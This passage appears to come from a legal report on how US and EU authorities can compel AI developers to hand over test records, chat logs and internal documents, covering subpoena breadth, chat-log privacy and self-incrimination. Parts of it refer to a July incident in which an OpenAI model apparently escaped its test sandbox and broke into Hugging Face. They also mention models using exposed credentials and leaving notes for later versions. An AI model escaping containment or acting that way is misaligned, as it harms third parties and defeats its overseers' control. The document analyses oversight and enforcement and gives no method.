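New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to investigators, because it would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended text largely follows California's law, which has no such requirement.

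New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The federal government also briefly had a reporting requirement for AI developers. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

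The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, the results of their red-teaming, and what they had done about any problems. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. Because the legal basis was national defence, the department could ask directly about biological weapons or cyberattacks without having to tie its questions to misleading advertising. Critics objected that Congress had intended the statute to secure supplies for defence, not to supervise software, and no court settled the point.

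The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make them quarterly but never finalized it. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report. A later president could try the same approach if Congress keeps the underlying statute in force.

### Two proposals in Congress

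The main federal AI safety bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

The bill would give officials access to records mainly through outside auditors. Every large developer would have to hire one each year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer could restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises.

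Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed verifier to assess how they handle catastrophic risks, including risks from models used only inside the company. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months, and the department could order an extra assessment after a serious incident.

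The developer and the verifier would have to keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years and give them to the Commerce Department and the US Attorney General on request. If the verifier had relied on transcripts of a failed test, officials could obtain them without alleging deception or unfairness. This is the closest American proposal to Article 91, but it covers only material that supports the report. Officials would still need another power to get files that the verifier never asked for.

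The bill would also require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face escape would therefore be much easier to classify as an incident than it is under California's law. One weakness is the threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Commerce Department could raise by regulation but not lower. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build dangerous models below the threshold.

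Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, also relies on outside evaluators. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), they would register with the Commerce Department and warn it of an imminent risk within 72 hours. However, they could certify themselves, as *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out. Critics fear that evaluators would compete to offer developers the easiest audits.

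To block a model under this draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court with a detailed case of its own, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluator. The department would need access to the underlying test results to prove a danger, because a 72-hour warning may contain only the evaluator's conclusions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order without first persuading a court.

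Hashim reports that both proposals would displace state laws aimed at frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Both would leave child-safety laws in place. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft is also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic argued that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal, Quartz reported.

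In return, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opted in receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and sue developers for violations. Their access to the verifiers' work is less certain. One clause lets them receive the assessment reports, but another has the developer send them a redacted copy, and only federal officials may request supporting materials.

Neither proposal would necessarily end the state subpoenas, because those depend on general consumer laws. New York's June subpoena would probably survive, since it mainly concerns how ChatGPT treats its users. California's is at greater risk because OpenAI could argue that a state demanding records of how it contains experimental models is in effect regulating frontier AI. A court would have to decide that from the exact wording of the federal law. Anthropic has conceded that its wording on state laws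 was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

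## How broad a demand may be

Even an authority with clear legal power can ask for too much. American courts mainly ask whether the records are relevant to the investigation and whether producing them would be an unreasonable burden. EU courts ask whether the authority needs the records for its stated purpose, so the authority must first explain what it suspects. Both tests can permit very large demands.

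### Relevance and burden in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. The leading case on how this applies to company records is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Okla. Press Pub. Co. v. Walling* (1946). A federal official had subpoenaed two newspaper companies' payroll records, along with records of where they sold their papers and got their news. The companies argued that the official first had to prove that federal wage law covered them. The Court disagreed and let the official collect the records to find out whether the law applied and whether the companies had broken it, even if nobody had filed a charge. The investigation needed a lawful purpose, the records had to be relevant, and the list of them had to be "adequate, but not excessive" for the inquiry.

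This decision weakens an objection OpenAI might raise, that consumer law does not cover tests of a model it never sold. A state can probably demand the facts it needs to determine whether the law covers those tests, even if it turns out not to.

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even "official curiosity" could justify an agency's demand for information. The FTC wanted salt producers to report on whether they were obeying an earlier order, although it had no evidence that they were not. The Court compared the agency to a grand jury and set three conditions that courts still use: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

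The Court limited how broad a demand may be in 1924, when it stopped the FTC from searching all of a tobacco company's papers "in the hope that something will turn up", and *Morton Salt* did not overrule that decision. But volume alone is a weak objection. The Court also enforced a subpoena for all of a company's letters, telegrams and account books from a fifteen-month period. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court held that a demand is too burdensome only if it threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder the company's normal operations. A developer with thousands of employees and its own data centres could rarely show that.

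A company also has to try to negotiate the scope of a demand. The salt producers had challenged the FTC's power to issue any order and had never asked for a narrower one, so the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider whether the order was too broad.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* added the right to have a demand reviewed before complying with it. A city ordinance required hotels to keep guest details for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) reports that the Supreme Court struck it down 5–4 because hotel owners had no chance to challenge a demand first. The ABA Journal's *4th Amendment is violated by law* reports that the majority described its ruling as narrow, holding that an owner must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing penalties for refusing it.

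Most demands for AI records already meet this standard, because the agency must ask a court to enforce them. *Patel* would matter more if a legislature let inspectors walk into a laboratory and read its logs on the spot. The late fees on the FTC's Section 6(b) orders are a harder case, since they may build up before a judge reviews the order. In *Morton Salt*, the Court left open what judges could do if the government let penalties build up while avoiding a court test.

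### Necessity and reasons in EU law

European courts have decided more cases on competition investigations than on AI. The competition regulation and Article 91 of the AI Act require a request to state much the same things, so the competition cases are the best guide to how broad an AI request may be.

The most important of these cases is *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), which the European Commission lost at the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Commission had sent a German cement maker a 94-page questionnaire about transactions in twelve countries over ten years. It described the suspected conduct in only a few lines, as restrictions on imports, market-sharing, price coordination and "related" practices in cement and related products. The Court annulled the request because the reasons were too vague for the company or a judge to tell whether the information was necessary.

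The timing of the request also counted against the Commission. An authority may describe its suspicions in general terms at the start of an investigation, when it knows little. But the Commission made this request more than two years after the first inspections and after several earlier rounds of questions, when it could have been more precise. The same reasoning could apply to the July incidents. In October the Commission could reasonably ask OpenAI and Anthropic broad questions about what had happened, but now that it has their replies, any further request should identify more precisely which failure it suspects.

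The EU courts let the Commission demand a lot of work from a company if the reasons are good enough. Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, challenged a request for information about its prices, which the Commission sent after formally accusing it of selling chips below cost. Qualcomm argued that the questions went beyond the original accusation and forced it to compile data at great expense. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected these arguments in 2019, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in 2021. An AI developer could similarly have to do some analysis for the Commission, such as counting the test runs in which a model reached the internet.

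The Meta cases are about internal documents, which the Commission often finds with search terms. In 2020 it ordered Meta to hand over three managers' documents containing certain phrases, and threatened a fine of €8 million a day, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023). The phrases included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", which are common enough to appear in many irrelevant emails. Meta said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019.

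The General Court ruled for the Commission and against Meta in May 2023. It held that information is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when requesting it, that it may help establish whether a company has broken the law. This test is close to the American test of reasonable relevance. The court also refused to judge the search terms as a whole, which makes long lists hard to challenge. Meta could not use a few bad terms to show that the rest were just as bad.

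Meta appealed. At a hearing in November 2025, the Commission's lawyer said that competition authorities everywhere used search terms and that the list contained hundreds of terms, not thousands as Meta alleged, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta slams EU's aberrant antitrust demands for data on Facebook* (2025). In February 2026 an advocate general, who advises the judges, recommended dismissing both appeals, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). Such opinions do not bind the Court, although it usually follows them.

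### Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI

The subpoena that Alabama sent to OpenAI on 20 August 2026 is a good test of these rules because its full text is public. It made sixteen requests and gave the company until 14 September to answer. Eight concern the July break-in and the tests that led to it. The other eight have no start date and extend to any model that OpenAI has tested.

| Subject | Requests | What Alabama wants |
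|---|---|---|
| The July break-in and the tests behind it | 1–7, 10 | Staff involved, systems affected, how OpenAI found out, safety measures, everything on the unreleased model, harm caused |
| Other misbehaviour by OpenAI's models | 11, 12, 13, 15 | Other intrusions, use of exposed credentials, notes that models left for later versions |
| Testing in general | 8, 9, 14, 16 | Staff who raised concerns and the related documents, safety rules for every evaluation, all advanced hacking tests |

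The definitions make the requests broader still. The Alabama Attorney General defines "relating to" as "to be relevant in any way to the subject matter in question". The term covers anything that directly or indirectly refers to a subject, comments on it or gives its background, and anything someone used to reach an opinion about it. If an engineer read a general paper on computer security before designing the July test, the paper would arguably relate to the test. Lawyers often use definitions like this to stop a company from withholding an important document on a technicality, and they expect to negotiate over the rest.

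The technical instructions suit office email better than an AI laboratory's records. OpenAI must supply most documents as page images, but spreadsheets and databases in their original form. It must include every draft, describe any relevant document it no longer has, and name whoever destroyed it. It may withhold documents covered by legal privilege if it lists them. An employee must sign a sworn statement that the search was complete.

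Alabama cannot punish OpenAI for missing the deadline without going to court. *Section 8-19-9* of the Code of Alabama (2023) lets the attorney general ask a court to order compliance if a company disobeys a subpoena "without lawful excuse". OpenAI could then argue that the demand is too broad. It could also dispute whether an Alabama court has power over records held in San Francisco.

When Alabama announced the subpoena, OpenAI said it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities (Egypt Independent, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). On 16 September, two days after the deadline, Robertson, the lawyer leading the investigation, said that her office had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, *Katherine Robertson*, 2026). She did not say that OpenAI had refused anything. The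 two sides may have been negotiating, as usually happens with a demand this broad.

### Four requests under both tests

The American test is whether a court would enforce each request. The European test applies as if the Commission had sent OpenAI the same text under Article 91, with the AI Act in place of Alabama's consumer law.

The subpoena as a whole would then be inadequately reasoned, because it names the Deceptive Trade Practices Act but never says whom OpenAI may have deceived, or how. A press release by the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) adds that the state wants to know whether OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe broke consumer law and still puts residents at risk. EU judges do consider context, but a press release issued four days later would do little to make up for reasons missing from the request itself. The requests about July would have the best chance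 of surviving, because the subpoena describes that incident in detail and the investigation had only just begun.

Request 5 asks OpenAI to describe the safety measures in the tests that led to the break-in. It is relevant and specific, and would take little work to answer. The only difficulty under American law is a technical one, which is that Alabama's statute mentions documents, physical evidence and oaths, but not written answers. OpenAI might therefore argue that the state has to get this information from documents or a sworn witness. Article 91 has no such gap, so the Commission would only need to connect the question to a duty under the AI Act, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks.

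Request 7 covers "all materials" relating to the unreleased model in the July tests. Read literally, that includes the weights, the training data, the code and every message in which an employee mentioned the model. Most of this is unrelated to deceiving consumers. An American judge would probably narrow the request instead of cancelling it, perhaps to records of the model's hacking ability, its earlier misbehaviour and the decision to test it with reduced safeguards. In the EU, the request would probably fail as written, because the Commission must specify the information it wants and show why it needs it. The Commission could instead examine the weights and code under Article 92.

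In Request 9, Alabama asks for all documents about any concern that staff raised over model testing. This could produce the most important evidence in the case. If employees had warned that the test environment was insecure while OpenAI was assuring the public that its testing was safe, the state would have the start of a deception claim. But the word "concern" might cover thousands of routine bug reports, since raising concerns is part of a red-teamer's job. A sensible compromise would limit the request to warnings about containment and monitoring from the previous year or two, and American courts often approve such limits. The Commission could get similar material by naming the relevant managers and a list of search terms, as it did with Meta. A specific search term like "sandbox escape" would be much easier to defend than a vague one like "big question".

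Request 16 covers all materials on any past or present test in which OpenAI prompts its models to attempt advanced hacking. Alabama can fairly argue that these materials are relevant, because earlier tests could show whether the July failure was isolated. But the request includes every transcript for every model, and OpenAI may have as many as Anthropic had to search. The files would be easy to copy but hard to check for working attack methods, passwords and other companies' data. An American court might order summaries of all the tests and full transcripts only for runs in which a model left its test environment. The Commission could justify requesting hacking tests of models on the European market, but would find it harder to justify requesting old experiments on models that OpenAI never released.

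OpenAI would therefore probably have to hand over most of the July records under either system, and a narrower selection of the rest. It might also argue that the demand was retaliation for something it had said, but that free-speech objection does not depend on how broad the demand is.

### Logs of users' conversations

Alabama's requests mostly concern tests that OpenAI's own staff set up. Logs of ordinary ChatGPT use are more sensitive because they contain what members of the public typed, including medical worries and confessions. These users usually have no part in negotiations between the company and the authority.

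The best-known ruling on chat logs comes from a copyright case in New York. The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced them. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversations. The publishers asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample, saying that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. It proposed to search the sample and produce only those that involved the publishers' work.

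In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The court found that conversations containing no copied articles were also relevant. OpenAI was relying on fair use, a defence that depends partly on whether ChatGPT replaces the original articles, and the publishers could not measure how often it did so from only the conversations OpenAI had selected.

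The court accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but thought three protections were enough: the sample was a tiny share of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the conversations and how they could use them. OpenAI compared the users to people whose phones the government had tapped. Stein rejected the comparison because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He also found no rule that a court must choose the least intrusive way of getting evidence.

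OpenAI did the de-identification itself, with software that removed personal identifiers and other private information such as passwords. This reduces the risk to users but cannot eliminate it, because the details of what people write can reveal who they are. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with users' names replaced by numbers. New York Times reporters identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. The court's restrictions on access therefore protect users at least as much as the software does.

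The New York order is only a partial guide to what a regulator could get. The logs were relevant partly because of OpenAI's own defence, and a regulator that has not yet sued has no such defence to point to. A regulator can act without bringing a claim, but the Fourth Amendment limits what it can take, while a newspaper faces no such limit. The government's purpose may also differ. The publishers wanted statistics, which they could get from anonymous conversations, whereas a prosecutor investigating a shooting wants the suspect's own chats, identified by name.

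The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may protect those chats. This federal law restricts how the government can get the contents of people's messages from companies that carry, store or process them. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as a user's name and payment method. For the contents, investigators generally get a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime. The statute allows a subpoena for some stored messages, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for email. OpenAI's policy also requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives American authorities the contents of conversations.

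Congress wrote the Act before chatbots existed, and it is uncertain how the Act applies to them. ChatGPT resembles a service that processes data for its users, which the Act covers. However, the Act protects the contents held by such a service only if the company has no right to read them for other purposes, and OpenAI uses many conversations to train its models. OpenAI is also arguably the recipient of the messages, not just the carrier. If the Act does apply, civil regulators such as the FTC, which cannot get a criminal search warrant, might have to rely on users' consent or on the company's own summaries and statistics. The Act would not protect transcripts of internal tests in which no member of the public took part.

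EU data protection law applies more clearly to chatbot logs. A company may hand over personal data when the law obliges it to, but the authority must ask for no more than it needs. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a Latvian tax office's demand that a classified-ads website hand over information about car advertisements, including sellers' phone numbers. The court held that the tax office could collect such data only as far as its specific purposes required, and for no longer a period than was strictly necessary.

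EU law is stricter than the New York ruling. Stein did not require the publishers to use the least intrusive method, but under EU law data collection is generally not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. If the Commission wanted 20 million European conversations, it would have to explain why a smaller sample or a targeted search would not be enough.

The Meta cases show one way to handle the most sensitive files. After Meta complained that the search terms would turn up employees' private information, the president of the General Court ordered a special procedure in 2020, under which Meta put documents with sensitive personal data, such as medical details, in a virtual data room. Commission officials could examine them there with Meta's lawyers present, and only the relevant ones went into the case file. The General Court later approved this procedure, according to the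 Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*. Meta objected in its appeal that there was no such filter for other personal information mixed with business records, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024). A data room could work for a few thousand flagged conversations, but for millions the Commission would need software for the first round of sorting, and it would have to decide whether to trust the developer to run it.

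## Self-incrimination in American law

Even when a demand is not too broad, a person can refuse parts of it if complying would help convict them of a crime. American companies do not have this right, even when they are the suspect. OpenAI therefore cannot rely on it in Florida, where prosecutors are investigating whether the company shares criminal responsibility for a shooting. Employees who have to find and explain the company's files can still use the right to protect themselves.

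### What the Fifth Amendment protects

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution provides that no person "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". It binds the states as well as the federal government. Anyone who wants to use this privilege must meet four conditions:

- The government must be compelling them, usually by threatening to fine or jail them if they refuse.
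- It must be compelling testimony, which means communicating a fact or a belief. A suspect may have to give a blood sample, but does not have to explain how the blood got on the carpet.
- The testimony must be incriminating. In *Hoffman v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court included answers that would merely supply a link in the chain of evidence. Fear of losing a job or a lawsuit is not enough.
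- They must be human, and protecting themselves. Nobody can use the privilege to shield a colleague or an employer.

Witnesses can also claim the privilege in a civil lawsuit or before an agency such as the FTC, as long as a prosecutor could later use the answer. They normally have to claim it question by question. Innocent people may claim it too, since a truthful answer can make them look guilty.

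### The collective entity rule

The Supreme Court first denied the privilege against self-incrimination to companies in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). A grand jury investigating the tobacco trade had ordered Edwin Hale, a company's secretary and treasurer, to bring its contracts and letters. The Court held that Hale could not claim the privilege for the company because a corporation had none. It also held that the Fourth Amendment did protect the company and that this subpoena was too broad.

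Later cases applied the rule to smaller and less formal organisations. *United States v. White* (1944) extended it to a trade union, and *Bellis v. United States* (1974) to a law firm with three partners. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court applied it by five votes to four to a man who owned all the shares in his business. His wife and mother were directors but had no real authority. Under the resulting collective entity rule, an organisation cannot claim the privilege, and whoever holds its records must hand them over even if the records incriminate the holder.

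Anyone defending the rule that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination has to explain why they lack this right when they have so many others, including free speech. The wording of the Fifth Amendment does not settle the question, because it gives a "person" the privilege, due process of law, and protection from a second trial for the same offence, and courts apply the last two to companies.

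*Hale* relied mainly on the premise that the state creates a corporation and grants its powers, so the state may inspect the corporation's books to see whether it has abused those powers. The same reasoning would justify unlimited searches, which *Hale* forbade. The premise also fails to explain *White* and *Bellis*, since neither a union nor a partnership needs a state charter.

Another premise is that the privilege exists to spare people a cruel choice between confessing, lying under oath and going to jail for silence. A company has no conscience to violate and cannot go to jail. This is a better answer to the objection about other rights, because it is based on the purpose of each right. Speech is useful to listeners whoever is speaking, and the Supreme Court upheld companies' right to political speech in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). In the same decision, it gave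 the privilege against self-incrimination as an example of a "purely personal" protection that companies lack. However, the privilege also makes the government find its own evidence, which could benefit an accused company as much as an accused person.

The Court also reasons that employees hold a company's records as its agents, so handing them over is the company's act, not theirs. In his *Braswell* dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy attacked this as a fiction, because the owner himself would have to gather the papers and might go to prison. The majority partly conceded the point by limiting how prosecutors could use the act against the owner, which would have been unnecessary if the act were purely the company's.

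The last premise is practical. Most evidence of corporate crime is in corporate records, and the Supreme Court warned in *White* that many laws would be impossible to enforce if organisations could withhold them. Courts do not usually deny a constitutional right just because it is inconvenient, and prosecutors could still use search warrants. But a warrant requires probable cause, which investigators may not have until they have seen the records. European courts allow companies a limited privilege without making enforcement impossible, so the Court probably exaggerated in *White*.

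The rule is therefore easiest to defend for a company like OpenAI, which can hand over a policy manual without any individual having to confess anything. It is much harder to defend for a company with one owner, who may be the only person prosecutors could convict using the company's records.

### Documents that already exist

The privilege gives even individuals little protection for what they have already written. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the tax authorities wanted papers that accountants had prepared for two sets of taxpayers. The Court held that the contents were not compelled testimony, because nobody had forced anyone to write them. An engineer ordered to hand over a private notebook containing the sentence "we should not have run this test" is in much the same position, because the state did not compel the engineer to write it.

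*Fisher* also recognised that handing over a document can itself be testimony, because it confirms that the document exists, that the person has it, and that the person believes it matches the subpoena's description. This principle, called the act-of-production doctrine, does not protect the person if those facts are a "foregone conclusion", meaning that the government already knows them and learns almost nothing from the handover.

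*United States v. Hubbell* (2000) shows how much the doctrine can protect. Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official, received a subpoena for eleven broad categories of papers. He claimed the privilege, received immunity for the act of producing them, and handed over 13,120 pages. Prosecutors then used the pages to charge him with tax crimes and fraud. The Supreme Court threw out the case because the prosecutors had needed Hubbell's knowledge to find and sort the papers. The Court compared this to making a suspect reveal the combination to a safe rather than hand over a key.

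Prosecutors therefore take a risk when they send an individual a vague subpoena. If they ask for "all documents relating to unsafe tests", the recipient has to decide which tests were unsafe, and that choice is testimony. A request for an email sent to a particular colleague on 5 July is safer, provided the prosecutors can show they already know the person subpoenaed has it.

The required-records doctrine is an exception. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to hand over sales records that wartime price controls required him to keep, even though they helped to convict him. Later cases set three conditions:

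1. The law requiring the records must mainly regulate an activity, not hunt for criminals.
2. The records must be of a kind that the business would normally keep.
3. They must have some "public aspects", usually because the business is subject to official supervision.

If Congress required every AI developer to keep transcripts of its hacking tests, the transcripts would probably fall under the required records doctrine, which removes the privilege against self-incrimination for some records that the law requires people to keep. The doctrine would make no difference to OpenAI, which has no such privilege because it is a company, but it could matter to an individual who develops models without forming one. Existing state laws on frontier AI are unlikely to affect such a person because they apply only to very large training runs.

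### Employees and executives

An employee in charge of company files must produce them, but under *Braswell* prosecutors may not tell the jury that this particular employee did so. They may say that the company produced the files, and the jury may infer from the employee's job that the employee had seen them. Prosecutors may also use the contents. If an executive wrote an incriminating email, they can show it to the jury at the executive's trial.

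Employees have much stronger protection when officials ask them questions. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official told a grand jury that he did not have the union's books and refused to say where they were. The Supreme Court reversed his contempt conviction. He had to produce any union records he held, but the government could not make him incriminate himself by explaining what had happened to the rest. But an employee may have to confirm that the documents produced are the ones the subpoena asked for.

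An engineer could therefore be required to hand over a test log but still refuse to explain why the test ran without its usual safeguards. The same applies to chief executives, including any the FTC wants to question. They keep the privilege when they take the job, but they cannot use it to protect the company's reputation or share price.

A company cannot avoid answering written questions by assigning them to someone who will claim the privilege against self-incrimination. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), it must appoint someone who can answer without incriminating themselves. That person may need to gather facts from colleagues, including some who would refuse to answer officials directly.

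These protections apply to pressure from the government. A private employer can usually dismiss a researcher who refuses to talk to its own investigators, and may pass the researcher's answers to prosecutors. The protections may still apply if the government is effectively running the company's investigation, as a federal judge in New York found in *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a case about a bank.

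### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the investigation on 21 April 2026. Prosecutors had read ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who was accused of killing two people and wounding six at Florida State University a year earlier. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), Ikner had asked when the campus was busiest and how many victims it would take to attract media attention.

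Florida's theory is that OpenAI may have been an accomplice. Anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime in Florida is as responsible as the perpetrator, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges.

But ChatGPT is not a person, and the suspect is a corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida attorney general issues subpoenas in ChatGPT probe over FSU shooting* (2026). American law normally holds a company guilty when an employee commits a crime while doing their job, at least partly for the company's benefit. An accomplice must also intend to help the crime happen, so prosecutors would have to find an employee with that intent or persuade a court to accept a new theory. Uthmeier's complaint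 that Ikner's questions should have triggered a warning to the police suggests carelessness instead. Manslaughter by culpable negligence requires less than intent, but that is not the theory he announced.

OpenAI denied responsibility and said it was cooperating. A spokeswoman argued that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has made a similar argument in private lawsuits over the shooting.

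The April subpoenas asked for less than this theory might suggest:

- policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and on cooperating with the police and reporting crimes, from March 2024 to 17 April 2026, with the dates of any changes;
- charts of OpenAI's executives and senior managers on three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting;
- a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT on those dates, with their roles;
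- the company's public statements about the shooting.

"Internal training materials" probably means guidance for staff. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) instead describes them as policies on training the language model, which could include some training records. The list does not mention internal evaluations or chat logs, but prosecutors already had Ikner's chat logs. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI messages were in evidence in his case.

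The charts and the staff list may be the most useful items, because they would show prosecutors whose knowledge to investigate. Uthmeier told reporters in September that his office was examining how much executives knew and what they had intended in the chatbot's design. He said, roughly, that a company can't be locked up. A state can imprison executives, however, and they have the privilege against self-incrimination.

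On April 27, Uthmeier expanded the investigation to include the murders of two University of South Florida students after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Florida AG probes ChatGPT's role in USF student killings* (2026). The investigation was still ongoing in September, with no announced charges against OpenAI.

That month, Uthmeier also proposed a new law to punish companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. His office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reported that he planned to seek the law in the legislative session that begins in March. The proposal may be a sign that he doubts the accomplice theory will work. The state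 could not use the new law in the present case, because the Constitution forbids punishing past conduct under a new criminal law.

### What OpenAI, a researcher and a founder could refuse

OpenAI could not use the privilege to refuse any of the April requests, although it is the suspect. It could object that a subpoena for documents does not require it to write a new staff list, or that a request is too broad. If the list already exists, OpenAI must hand it over, even if the list leads prosecutors to a witness who destroys the company's defence.

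Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI wrote a memo in 2024 warning that ChatGPT would help users plan attacks, and Florida subpoenas the researcher by name. The researcher would have to produce the memo from the company's files, but could refuse to hand over a personal diary if prosecutors did not already know about it and handing it over would be incriminating. The rule for work messages on a personal phone is less clear, because a court may treat them as company records wherever the researcher keeps them.

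Employees who leave the company might gain the act-of-production privilege for company documents they still have. The federal appeals court in New York lets former employees claim it, but the one that covers Florida does not.

The researcher could refuse to answer questions only if the answers created a real risk of conviction. A researcher who warned about a danger and was ignored runs little risk of being convicted as an accomplice, but the risk of conviction is much greater for one who altered the memo after the subpoena arrived.

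Florida law automatically gives immunity to witnesses whom prosecutors subpoena in a criminal investigation. Under section 914.04 of the Florida Statutes, such a witness must testify, but the state cannot use the testimony against them except in a prosecution for perjury. The Constitution also bars the state from using other evidence that the testimony leads to. Prosecutors therefore have a reason not to question a suspect too early. If the witness is a researcher who lives in California, Florida prosecutors would also need a California judge to order the researcher to come to Florida.

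A founder who is the sole owner of a small AI company would have to hand over its records under *Braswell*, which involved almost the same facts. The Supreme Court left open whether this rule applies when the founder is also the company's only employee, because a jury would then know who produced the records even if prosecutors never said so. Federal appeals courts in New York and California have refused to make an exception for one-person companies. The founder could still refuse to answer questions personally, but the company might have to appoint someone else to answer for it.

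The founder would have more protection without a company. In *United States v. Doe* (1984), the Supreme Court let a man who owned several unincorporated businesses claim the act-of-production privilege for their records. Two founders who each work alone, doing the same work with the same files, could therefore have different rights because only one had registered a company. This is the strongest argument against applying the rule to very small firms.

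### Parallel civil and criminal investigations

Florida is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced the suit on 1 June in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) and confirmed that the criminal investigation was continuing. The state alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, so the civil case could reveal internal evaluations and staff messages that the April subpoenas did not request.

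A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The evidence included the Hugging Face break-in and a news report about tens of thousands of other incidents (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Much of this evidence was therefore already public, and it does not show whether the civil lawyers had used anything from the criminal subpoenas.

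The government may generally run civil and criminal investigations at the same time and share evidence between them. In *Kordel*, federal officials sent written questions to a food-supplement company in a civil case and then used the answers to convict its executives. The Supreme Court allowed this, partly because the executive who answered could have claimed the privilege but did not. It suggested that the result might differ if the government had brought the civil case solely to get evidence for a prosecution.

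Officials also may not trick witnesses. In 2005 a federal judge in Alabama dismissed perjury charges against Richard Scrushy, the head of a hospital company, because prosecutors had secretly influenced how civil investigators questioned him. In *United States v. Stringer* (2008), an appeals court allowed close cooperation between civil investigators and prosecutors because the investigators had not lied to the witnesses and had given them a standard form warning that prosecutors might receive their evidence.

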